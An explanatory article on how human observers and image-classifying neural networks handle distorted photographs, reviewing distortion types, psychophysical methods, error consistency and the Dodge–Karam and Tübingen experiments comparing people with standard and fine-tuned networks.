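# How people and neural networks generalize across types of image distortion

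## How recognition of distorted images is measured

People can usually tell what a photograph shows through blur, grain, fading or falling snow. Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers study this ability by damaging ordinary photographs by a known amount and counting how often a person or a computer program still names the object. In this research, a distortion (or "corruption" in some papers) is a change to an image that leaves the correct label unchanged, so a noisy picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Giving people and programs the same test is useful in practice, because car cameras will be used in weather their makers did not plan for, and in science, because some researchers have proposed these programs as models of human vision.

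### Networks, ImageNet and training

The programs are neural networks that take in the colour values of an image's pixels and output a score for each category on a fixed list. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, called weights, combines the results and passes on a transformed value. During training, a learning procedure runs through a large set of labelled images and adjusts the weights so that the correct labels score higher. Researchers then measure accuracy on images that were not in the training set. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, warn that the units are a very simplified version of real neurons, so experiments are needed to determine whether a network behaves like a person.

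The usual training material is ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Its best-known competition supplied 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, many of them very specific, including over a hundred dog breeds. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. An error meant that the true label was not among the program's five best guesses. The best networks later got below 1%. Researchers turned to distorted images partly because clean photographs had become too easy to reveal much.

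Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on new images. Data augmentation means altering images during training by cropping, mirroring or adding noise. A distortion-trained network is one trained on distorted images by either method. A standard network is one trained only on ordinary images, with no distortions deliberately added.

### The distortions

Many later studies distort images with the methods that Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues used in their Tübingen experiments, published in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). In the formulas below, $x$ is a pixel's original brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x'$ is its brightness after distortion.

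- Contrast reduction pulls every pixel towards mid-grey: $x' = cx + (1-c)/2$. At a contrast of $c = 0.3$, black becomes 0.35 and white becomes 0.65.
- Uniform noise adds an independent random number to each pixel: $x' = x + u$, with every value of $u$ between $-w$ and $w$ equally likely. The noise width $w$ sets the distortion level.
- Gaussian noise works the same way, except that the random number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Small changes are common and large ones rare.
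- Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel black or white with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone.

Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to a person, but uniform noise shifts nearly every pixel by a limited amount, whereas salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. The Tübingen experimenters converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding either kind of noise, so their uniform-noise results are for low-contrast images. The reduced contrast left room for uniform noise up to a width of 0.35 without pushing any pixel past black or white. Above that width they clipped the values, which affected 44.4% of pixels at a width of 0.9.

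Explaining the remaining distortions requires the idea of spatial frequency, which is how finely brightness varies across an image. In a picture of a zebra in front of an evening sky, the sky fades once from bottom to top, the stripes alternate perhaps twenty times across the animal, and the hairs of the mane alternate hundreds of times. The sky has low spatial frequency, the stripes medium, and the hairs high. If you walk away from the picture, the hairs disappear first and then the stripes merge into grey, while the sky and the general shape of the animal remain.

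The Fourier transform breaks any image into a sum of smooth stripe patterns. Each pattern has a fineness (its frequency), an orientation, a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). In photographs, amplitude falls roughly in proportion to 1 over the frequency. Independent pixel noise has, on average, the same strength at every frequency, so it hides fine detail well before it affects broad shading. Spatially correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels take similar values, looks more like clouds than grain and puts more of its strength into the low frequencies.

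Low-pass filtering blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve, and a wider curve blurs the image more. In the 2018 experiments, the curve's standard deviation ranged from 1 to 40 pixels. High-pass filtering subtracts the blurred copy from the original and adds a constant grey, which leaves thin outlines on a plain background. Here a narrower curve distorts the image more, because the blurred copy is then almost identical to the original and subtracting it leaves almost nothing. At a standard deviation of 0.4 pixels, the picture is close to plain grey.

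Phase noise shifts the position of each stripe pattern by a random angle between $-w$ and $w$ degrees but keeps its strength. A sharp edge exists only where patterns of many frequencies line up, so edges fade as $w$ grows. When $w$ is 180, the positions are completely random. Eidolons, made with a software toolbox by the vision scientist Jan Koenderink and colleagues, are images scrambled in a way meant to resemble how objects look in the corner of the eye. A parameter called reach sets how strong the scrambling is, and a second, coherence, sets how far local structure survives when the global layout breaks up. Hardly anyone can have seen eidolons in daily life, so they are useful for testing whether human robustness depends on familiarity.

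ImageNet-C is a ready-made collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 distortions at five levels each, 75 combinations in all, to ImageNet's validation photographs. They chose distortions with everyday causes:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in dim light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper, from bit errors).
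- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these 15 distortions, and to say so clearly if they did. They allowed training on other distortions, including uniform noise. This leaves something of a loophole, because uniform noise is similar to the Gaussian noise in the test. They also divided each network's errors by AlexNet's on the same distortion, so that hard distortions would not dominate the average. The benchmark does not include human scores.

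### A glance and a forced choice

Human scores come from laboratory tasks. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that lasts 2.2 seconds. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to hold the participant's gaze. The image follows for 200 milliseconds, spanning three degrees of the visual field, or about six centimetres on a screen a little over a metre away. A mask of cloud-like noise, the same size as the image, then replaces it for 200 milliseconds. Sixteen icons, one for each category, appear for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicks one, guessing if unsure. Five of the categories are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.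 A missed click counts as an error, but participants missed only 1.2% of trials.

The time limit makes the comparison between people and networks fairer. The networks in these experiments pass an image through their layers once. The brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, and a person with more time can move their eyes or think about what an unclear shape might be. People recognize ordinary photographs within a single fixation of under 200 milliseconds, which many vision scientists take as a sign that mostly one-way processing is enough. The short exposure limits people to roughly that kind of processing, and the mask interrupts processing that would otherwise continue after the image disappears. Neither eliminates feedback entirely, and the experimenters claim only to have minimized it as far as such methods allow.

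"Human accuracy" in these studies therefore means accuracy after a brief look, and people would do better with longer to look. Viewing times also vary between studies. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave participants 2.5 seconds to view each image and 2 more to answer. They also used a different list of 16 categories, which includes butterfly, snake and fruit, so human scores from the two designs are not interchangeable.

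The Tübingen experiments use few people and many trials. Each of the 2018 experiments had three to six participants, who sat in a dark room with a calibrated screen and a chin rest. Most completed 1,280 trials. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) argue for this design over online crowdsourcing because it controls timing, viewing distance and attention. The design is better suited to studying what human vision can do than how much people vary.

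A standard ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, which must be matched to the everyday categories. The researchers did this with WordNet, a dictionary-like database that records which things are kinds of other things, such as a German shepherd being a kind of dog. The 2021 study used the 227 classes that mapped to its 16 categories and ignored the rest. The category with the highest combined probability counted as the network's answer.

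The rule for combining the probabilities can change a network's answer. The 2018 experiments added them up for the pretrained networks, while the 2021 study averaged them. Suppose a network gives 0.003 to each of 100 dog breeds and 0.1 to each of two kinds of elephant. Adding gives 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for elephant, so the answer is dog. Averaging gives 0.003 for dog and 0.1 for elephant, so the answer is elephant. Averaging is better for this task because ImageNet training treats the 1,000 classes as about equally likely, which makes dogs in general very likely, but each of the 16 categories comes up equally often in the experiment. Dividing each category's sum by its number of classes corrects for this difference.

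### Accuracy curves and thresholds

Researchers plot accuracy against distortion level. The curve is usually S-shaped, with accuracy staying high while the distortion is weak, then falling steeply and levelling off near 6.25%. People and networks score alike at both ends of the curve, so differences between them show up in the steep part. To reduce a curve to one number, Geirhos and colleagues in 2017 estimated the recognition threshold, the distortion level at which accuracy crosses 50%, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measured points. If accuracy were 60% at a noise width of 0.1 and 40% at 0.2, the threshold would be 0.15.

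A threshold can be used to compare a person with a network on one distortion, but not to compare different distortions, because a blur of 10 pixels and a noise width of 0.2 have no common scale. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ranking conditions by how hard people find them. Averages over several levels have a related weakness, because they depend on which levels the experimenter picked. The 2021 study left out the undistorted images and every condition in which people scored below 20%.

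### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose a network scores badly, or well, on images with uniform noise. What that means depends on its training.

A standard network's score on noisy photographs shows how far learning from clean photographs carries over to noisy ones. If a network's training included uniform noise, a high score on new photographs with uniform noise shows that it can learn to handle that distortion from examples. Neither result shows whether learning one distortion helps with another. To measure that, the experimenter has to train the network on one distortion, such as salt-and-pepper noise, and test it on another, such as uniform noise.

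The distinction matters because the same kind of network can do very well in one comparison and very badly in another. In the 2018 experiments, networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on, but those trained on salt-and-pepper noise fell close to chance on uniform noise. A cross-distortion score also has to be compared with a standard network's score on the same images. An accuracy of 40% on blurred images after training on noise is an improvement if a standard network gets 25%, but a decline if it gets 55%.

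People do not fit neatly into any of the three. They have seen fog, rain and dirty windows all their lives, but, as Xu and colleagues point out, they have no finite training set that an experimenter could inspect. Networks trained on web images pose a milder version of the same problem. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large web collection, and easily found pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and compression of ImageNet-C. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect training on similar images, even though nobody deliberately added distortions to the training data.

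### Error consistency

Two observers can both score 70% but fail on different images. To detect this, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, a measure adapted from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. Error consistency can only be calculated if both observers respond to the same images. The 2018 experiments had drawn a different random set for each participant, so Geirhos and colleagues had to collect new human data for the 2021 study.

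Mark each response simply right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what two unrelated observers with the same accuracies, $p_1$ and $p_2$, would reach by luck: $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Then

$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

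If a person is right on 80% of images and a network is right on 60%, then by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so their expected agreement is 0.56. If they agree on 0.70 of the images, error consistency is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. Zero would mean they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value would mean that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

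Correcting for chance agreement changes the score a lot when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same one. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a corrected score slightly below zero.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. It also depends on accuracy. In the example above, one observer must be right and the other wrong on at least 20% of images because their accuracies differ by that much, which caps error consistency at about 0.55. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that it has a simple interpretation only when accuracies match. It is then the share of responses that one observer would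 have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the overlap. They also found that even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 data. When they reanalysed those data, the general gap held up, but many of the differences between networks did not.

People are also far from perfectly consistent with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), consistency between pairs of people from a group of ten averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The sensible ceiling for a network's consistency with people is the human-to-human figure on the same images, which is usually well below 1.

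## Blur and noise: the Arizona State experiments

Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University began testing networks on distorted photographs in 2016, a year before the first Tübingen comparison of networks with people. They tested only networks at first, and added human participants after fine-tuning turned out to help with just one distortion at a time.

### Which distortions hurt most

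Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks trained on ImageNet: a copy of AlexNet, the similar VGG-CNN-S, and the deeper VGG16 and GoogLeNet. The test images were 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, distorted by blur, Gaussian noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression or JPEG2000 compression. The standard deviation of the blur ranged from 1 to 9 pixels. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 10 to 100 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so the strongest noise was about 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale used above.

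Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy dropped a lot even at moderate blur, and a blur of 2 pixels was enough for VGG16 to label a Persian cat a toy poodle. At a noise level of 90, the networks averaged less than 20% accuracy. Dodge and Karam remarked that people could still recognize those pictures easily, but they had not yet measured this. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. Reduced contrast also had little effect.

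Any such ranking depends on the distortion levels tested, but gentle settings don't explain why compression and contrast appeared harmless, since JPEG quality went down to 2 and the contrast series ended in plain grey.

To see where blur and noise disrupt VGG16, Dodge and Karam examined the responses of its layers. The first 13 layers are convolutional: each slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Noise made many filters in the first layer respond, and the disturbance carried through to the last convolutional layer. Blur barely changed the first layer's responses but greatly changed those of the last convolutional layer. Dodge and Karam tentatively suggested that blur removes textures the network relies on. They examined these responses for only one photograph, of a cat, so this is more an illustration than a test.

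### Fine-tuning on one distortion

The obvious fix was to train networks on distorted images. In March 2017, Dodge and Karam tried this in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* with VGG16, the most robust of the four networks. They chose noise and blur as opposites, since noise adds false fine detail to an image and blur removes real fine detail.

The Arizona State researchers made their standard network by taking a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet, replacing its final layer to match the categories of a smaller dataset, and training it on undistorted images. They then fine-tuned one copy on noise and another on blur, using batches of 32 images. They left half of each batch undistorted to keep the network good at ordinary photographs, and distorted each remaining image at a random level, up to a standard deviation of 100 for noise or 10 pixels for blur. They also trained a network on both distortions,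 with a quarter of each batch noisy and a quarter blurred.

The score was the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion level, scaled so that 1.00 means perfect accuracy at every level. It is close to an average accuracy, so 0.58 means roughly 58% across the whole range. These are the results on Caltech101, a collection of pictures of common objects with 25 training images per category:

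| Network | Tested on noise | Tested on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Tuned on noise | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Tuned on blur | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Tuned on both | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Tuning on blur doubled the blur score and left the noise score exactly where it was. Tuning on noise raised the noise score by 0.21 and the blur score by 0.05. Dodge and Karam repeated the experiment on three more datasets: Caltech256, which is a larger collection of objects, Scene67, which consists of indoor scenes, and 50 classes of ImageNet. Subtracting the standard network's score from each tuned network's score gives the following changes:

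| Dataset | Noise-tuned, on noise | Noise-tuned, on blur | Blur-tuned, on blur | Blur-tuned, on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | +0.21 | +0.05 | +0.36 | 0.00 |
| Caltech256 | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| Scene67 | +0.29 | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.02 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | +0.25 | +0.02 | +0.39 | −0.03 |

The gains on the trained distortion range from 0.20 to 0.39. The changes on the other distortion range from −0.03 to +0.05, and their signs probably mean little. The tuned networks did badly on the other distortion mainly because the standard network had done badly on it and tuning barely changed that.

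Noise and blur are opposites, so this is a hard test of cross-distortion generalization. Training on one kind of noise might well help with another kind. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018) tested that in *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, using VGG16 and five distortions. On ImageNet, tuning on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise from 15% to 40%, and on speckle, another kind of noise, from 25% to 34%. It also cut accuracy on Gaussian blur from 30% to 12% and on motion blur from 26% to 11%. The tuning had probably damaged the network in general, since accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 93% to 50%. The losses on blur may therefore not reflect interference between noise and blur, which the Arizona State results do not show.

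The gain on salt-and-pepper noise is harder to reconcile with the Tübingen experiments of the same year, where networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed near chance on uniform noise. The two results involve different pairs of noise types, and the Tübingen networks were trained from scratch. In 2021, *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* also reported that the benefits of noise training extended somewhat to other distortions. Researchers were still working out which kinds of degraded training images help networks handle blur and noise when *Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) took up the question in May 2026.

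In Dodge and Karam's Caltech101 tests, the VGG16 network tuned on both distortions scored 0.80 on noise, matching the network tuned only on noise, and 0.68 on blur, against 0.71 for the network tuned only on blur. It was tuned with half as many images of each distortion per batch. This result deserves more attention than Dodge and Karam give it, because it shows that a single VGG16 can learn to handle both distortions, and that the network tuned only on noise lacked training on blurred images rather than capacity.

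### A team of specialists

Dodge and Karam nevertheless wanted to recover the last few hundredths, and they did it with a mixture of experts, an arrangement in which several networks answer and another network decides how much each answer counts. The experts were the standard, noise-tuned and blur-tuned networks. For each possible label, the mixture's probability is

$$p = w_{\text{clean}}\,p_{\text{clean}} + w_{\text{noise}}\,p_{\text{noise}} + w_{\text{blur}}\,p_{\text{blur}}$$

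where the three weights $w$ add up to 1. Suppose the picture is noisy, the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the experts give "cat" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.02 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.59.

The weights come from a small gating network that takes only the image as input, with no label for its distortion. To train it, Dodge and Karam first searched, for each distortion type and level, for the weights that made the correct labels most probable on held-out images. At mild levels the best weights were nearly equal, and at strong levels most of the weight went to the matching specialist. They then trained the gating network to predict these weights from the image. The gating network has about 98,500 parameters, compared with 135 million in each expert.

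On Caltech101, the mixture scored 0.80 on noise and 0.72 on blur, an average of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the single network tuned on both distortions. Its lead on the other datasets was between 0.02 and 0.05. These gains are small given that the mixture has three times as many parameters.

Dodge and Karam also tested smaller versions of the mixture, which reveal more about how networks adapt. In these, the experts shared either their early layers or their late ones. With separate early layers and shared late layers, the system averaged 0.77 on Caltech101 with 164 million parameters, slightly better than the full mixture with 405 million. With shared early layers and separate late layers, a system of about the same size got only 0.60. Most of the useful adjustment to noise or blur therefore happens early in the network, and the later layers can stay as they were after training on clean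 images.

None of this helps with a distortion that is missing from the training. The gating network has three outputs, so it would divide the weight for a photograph taken in fog among the clean, noise and blur experts, none of which was trained on fog. Handling fog would require training a fog expert and then retraining the gating network. Covering the 15 distortions of ImageNet-C this way, with no shared layers, would take 16 experts and more than 2 billion parameters, and a sixteenth distortion would require another expert and more retraining.

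Dodge and Karam called the system MixQualNet in the journal version, *Quality Robust Mixtures of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When Hossain and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, trained on all five of their distortions, it averaged 44.4% accuracy across the five. A single VGG16 tuned on all five averaged 43.5%, so the mixture had lost most of its advantage. Their own method averaged 48.1% without training on any of the test distortions. It splits each training image into frequency components, deletes those weaker than a random cutoff and reassembles the rest. The deleted components are mostly fine detail, so the method is somewhat related to training on blur. But it raised accuracy on all three kinds of noise, whereas tuning on blur in the Arizona State experiments had not improved accuracy on noise.

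### People against fine-tuned networks

A network's accuracy may drop because the network is poor or because the distortion has destroyed the information in the picture. Testing people helps distinguish the two, because if they can still name the object, enough information must be left. Dodge and Karam ran two human studies in 2017 and compared people and networks again in *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions* (2019), published in *ACM Transactions on Applied Perception*.

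In the first study, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants sorted photographs into ten dog breeds, including basenji, dalmatian and miniature poodle. They first spent about 11 minutes looking through 25 clean pictures of each breed. During the test they could look at each picture for as long as they liked, and they could bring back a breed's example pictures by pointing at its name, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They averaged 92.9% on clean photographs. One person scored 8%, worse than guessing, and the experimenters discarded that person's data.

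Blur went up to 10 pixels. Noise went up to 200, twice the earlier maximum, because people in a pilot test were still doing well at 100. The networks compared with people were VGG16, Inception v3 (a successor to GoogLeNet) and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Each had a standard version and versions tuned on noise or on blur, again with half the images in each batch left clean.

The networks were about as good as people on clean photographs, but people did much better than the standard networks on distorted ones. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap but left the networks far behind. The fine-tuned networks had only 250 dog photographs to learn from, in addition to their earlier ImageNet training. The small number of photographs may be part of the reason why they remained behind, since networks trained from scratch in the 2018 Tübingen experiments beat people on the distortion they had trained on.

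People also lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks lost it faster under noise. The chosen levels of blur and noise could explain either pattern alone, but not the difference between them, because people and networks faced the same levels. The choice of task could still matter, because dog breeds differ in details of the coat and face that blur hides. People might lose less accuracy under blur if they only had to tell a dog from a truck.

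### Starting from the strongest distortion

Each test picture had a clean version and five distorted ones. Participants who saw a mild version first could have recognized the heavily distorted one from memory, so Dodge and Karam showed the most distorted version first. If a participant answered wrong, a milder version appeared later, mixed in with other pictures, and this continued until the participant answered correctly or reached the clean photograph. After a correct answer, the picture did not return, and the participant got credit for every milder level as well. This also saved time, since nobody had to view all 1,200 images.

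The rule assumes that anyone who succeeds at one level would succeed at all milder levels. That is reasonable when the person recognizes the dog but wrong when they make a lucky guess, and the credit for lucky guesses builds up. With ten breeds, someone who guesses blindly every time is right on 10% of pictures at the strongest level. At the next level they get another chance at the remaining 90%, so their score rises to 19%, and at the three milder levels it reaches 27%, 34% and 41%. Pictures return only after a wrong answer, so an attentive participant could also improve their odds by ruling that answer out.

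The networks went through the same procedure, which was meant to keep the comparison fair but can favor people. Under strong distortion, the standard networks put nearly all pictures into one or two breeds. A network that always answers "dalmatian" correctly labels the same tenth of the pictures at every level, so extra attempts do not improve its score, while a person who varies their guesses gets another chance to be right with each attempt.

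There is also a bias in the other direction. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* recounts a 1964 experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Potter showed people blurred slides and gradually brought them into focus. The blurrier a slide was at the start, the worse people did at naming the object later. An early wrong idea seems to make the object harder to recognize. That would lower human scores at the milder levels but leave networks unaffected, since they process each image independently. The effect may be weaker when other pictures come in between, as they did here.

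I don't know which bias is larger. Neither applies at the strongest distortion level, where every picture is being shown for the first time and nobody has earned any credit yet, so the scores there are ordinary accuracies. The milder parts of the curves, and especially their slopes, are less reliable.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Dodge and Karam also compared the errors that people and networks made. For people and for each network, they tabulated how often each breed was mistaken for every other breed, removed the correct answers, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the human table and the network's. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two observers tend to confuse the same breeds. Unlike error consistency, it reflects which wrong answers an observer gives, but it doesn't reflect which individual pictures the observer gets wrong.

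The correlations were low, which Dodge and Karam took as a possible sign that people and networks represent images differently, but this is weak evidence. Ten breeds allow 90 possible confusions, and each network classified only 100 pictures at each level of a distortion, so even a network that got every picture wrong would average about one error per possible confusion. With so few errors, the correlation can be low even when the underlying tendencies are similar. Dodge and Karam acknowledged that at mild levels people made too few errors for the figure to be reliable. They also had no human-to-human correlation to compare it with. The networks' collapse into one or two breeds is better evidence of a difference because it is large and obvious, though fine-tuning greatly reduced it.

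### A tenth of a second

The second study, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), replaced unlimited viewing time with 100 milliseconds per image, too short for an eye movement. Eight people took part in a laboratory, classifying images from easy Caltech101 categories such as butterfly, elephant and flamingo. Even at that speed, they were right on 99.3% of clean images. The distortions, the descending procedure and the fine-tuning recipe were much the same as in the first study, with GoogLeNet in place of Inception v3.

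Each image was shown for half as long as in the Tübingen experiments, but it was followed by a plain fixation cross instead of a mask, so the shorter exposure does not mean that people had less time to process it.

People again did far better than the standard networks. This time fine-tuning brought the networks near human accuracy at most distortion levels, and people stayed ahead only at the strongest ones. The credit problem doesn't affect the strongest level, so that remaining lead is probably real, at least for these 8 people. The tuned ResNet-50 did best on noise, and the tuned VGG16 came closest to people on blur. The tuned networks' confusions also looked more like human ones, whereas the standard networks tended to give the same answer for every image under strong distortion.

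The second study gave people only a glance at each image, but it also used much easier categories, so the shorter viewing time may not be why people lost most of their advantage over the networks. Dodge and Karam pointed out that colour alone might be enough to sort these categories; a flamingo, for example, stays pink under heavy blur. They had made the task easier so that people could do it in 100 milliseconds, but this also made it easier for the networks. Separating the effects of viewing time and category difficulty would require testing people on dog breeds at 100 milliseconds or on the easier categories with unlimited time. In both studies, they compared people with fine-tuned networks, reasoning that people already have experience with blurred and noisy pictures, while standard networks are not trained on them.

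## People and standard networks on twelve distortions

Dodge and Karam mostly compared people with networks already tuned on noise or blur. The Tübingen experimenters compared people with standard networks and used more types of distortion. *Methods and measurements to compare men against machines* (Wichmann, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) explains why the task had to be made harder. A network that matches people on clean photographs, where both are nearly always right, may still recognize objects in a completely different way. If its accuracy also declines as human accuracy does when the images are distorted, there is much better reason to think it uses similar features.

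### Two rounds of experiments

The first round, which Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2017, covered greyscale conversion, reduced contrast, uniform noise and eidolons. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering, phase noise and three more distortions:

- Opponent colours replace each colour with its opposite, so that reddish areas turn greenish, but keep the brightness the same.
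- An equalized power spectrum sets the strength of each stripe pattern in the image to its average across all the test images, and leaves its position alone.
- Rotation turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

The eidolons count as three distortions, one for each coherence setting, which makes twelve in all. Every trial followed the 2.2-second sequence described earlier, with the image visible for 200 milliseconds. A session of 1,280 trials lasted 47 minutes without breaks.

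The 2018 paper reports 82,880 human trials, including the 39,680 from the 2017 paper. The other 43,200 came from six new experiments with six people each. In *Generalisation humans DNNs*, the public archive of the data, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues describe the later work as an extension of the earlier. Where the two papers agree about people's robustness to uniform noise or eidolons, the agreement is not a replication, because both report the same human data.

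The networks used in 2017 were AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. In 2018, GoogLeNet stayed, VGG-19 replaced VGG-16, and ResNet-152, a 152-layer version of ResNet-50, replaced AlexNet. All these designs date from 2012 to 2015, and later models have matched or beaten people on most of the same distortions.

### A little noise

The clearest result of the first round came from uniform noise. The table gives accuracy without noise and at a noise width of 0.1:

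| Observer | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

People started well below VGG-16 and slightly below GoogLeNet, so the gap under noise can't come from people simply being better at the task.

The networks' starting scores are probably higher than they would have been on new photographs. The experimenters took their test photographs from ImageNet's training set, so the standard networks had already learned from the same pictures, with labels, in colour and at full contrast. This matters for another claim in the 2017 paper, that networks already outperform people on undistorted ImageNet pictures seen at a glance. It matters less for noise, because the networks did worse than people there despite any advantage from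 familiar pictures.

Human scores may also be a little low because trials with different noise levels came in random order. Geirhos and colleagues note that people tend to do better when all the trials at one level are grouped together.

The gap can also be measured by comparing the noise levels at which people and networks reach the same accuracy. People fell to 45.6% accuracy at a noise width of 0.35. AlexNet fell to about that accuracy at 0.06, GoogLeNet at 0.08 and VGG-16 at 0.10. People therefore tolerated noise 3.5 to 6 times as wide. Noise power grows with the square of the width, so they tolerated roughly 12 to 34 times as much power.

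Noise with a width of 0.1 is strong relative to these greyscale pictures. At 30% contrast, their brightness spans only 0.3, and noise between −0.1 and 0.1 spans two thirds of that. On a full-contrast photograph, noise would need a width of 0.33 to be as strong. People saw equally faint pictures, so VGG-16's drop from 90% to 44% can fairly be compared with their results, but it does not predict how the network would do on an ordinary photograph with a noise width of 0.1. The noise-free condition was also in greyscale at 30% contrast, so the drops in the table are due to the noise alone. The experiment did not test how much smaller they would be at full contrast.

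### Which gaps were large

With all twelve distortions tested, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were about as good as the networks on the two colour changes and better on everything else, by a small or a large margin. These are descriptions of the accuracy curves, not a computed ranking. The last column shows how people did at one intermediate level, where there was one:

| Distortion | Human advantage | Human accuracy at one level |
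|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Almost none | 86.6% |
| Opponent colours | Almost none | One version only |
| Low contrast | Small | 47.6% at 5% contrast |
| Equalized power spectrum | Small | One version only |
| Phase noise | Small | 57.4% at 90 degrees |
| Uniform noise | Large | 45.6% at a width of 0.35 |
| Low-pass filtering | Large | 49.8% at 7 pixels |
| High-pass filtering | Large | 48.5% at 0.7 pixels |
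| Rotation | Large | 78.5% at 90 degrees |
| Eidolons (three settings) | Large | 75.3% at a reach of 8, full coherence |

Some of the small gaps are more informative than others. Opponent colours and equalized power each had only one version, which might be too mild to reveal a difference between people and networks. Equalizing the power spectrum changes a typical photograph little, since most photographs already have similar spectra. Contrast and phase noise included levels that made pictures almost or entirely unrecognizable, so a small gap there means that people and networks lost accuracy at similar levels of distortion.

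On greyscale pictures, the three networks lost 4.8 percentage points on average and people lost 1.9, but the ranges overlap. The three people lost 0.5, 1.3 and 3.9 points, and the last of these is more than GoogLeNet's 2.9 or VGG-16's 3.8. Only AlexNet, which lost 7.7, lost clearly more than any of the three people. The 2017 paper reports that all three networks did significantly worse without colour and that people did not, which makes the difference sound firmer than it is. Each network classified seven times as many pictures as a person did, so a loss that counted as significant for a network could be well within chance for a person.

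The contrast results depended on the image file format. The experimenters first saved their pictures as JPEGs, whose compression slightly damages faint images, and then repeated the test with PNG files, which lose almost nothing. With PNGs, average accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points for VGG-16 and 2.7 for people. VGG-16 was then ahead of people at the two lowest contrasts, and at 1% contrast it got 17.5% right while people were at chance. AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did as contrast fell. So in 2017, whether people were better than networks at low contrast depended on the network, whereas people were clearly better with noise. The file format made hardly any difference in the colour, noise and eidolon experiments.

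A weak signal can't explain why networks have trouble with rotated images. A rotated photograph has the same pixels as the original in a different arrangement, so no detail is lost. The trouble must come from having learned from mostly upright pictures. People also see most things upright, yet they got 78.5% right on images rotated 90 degrees.

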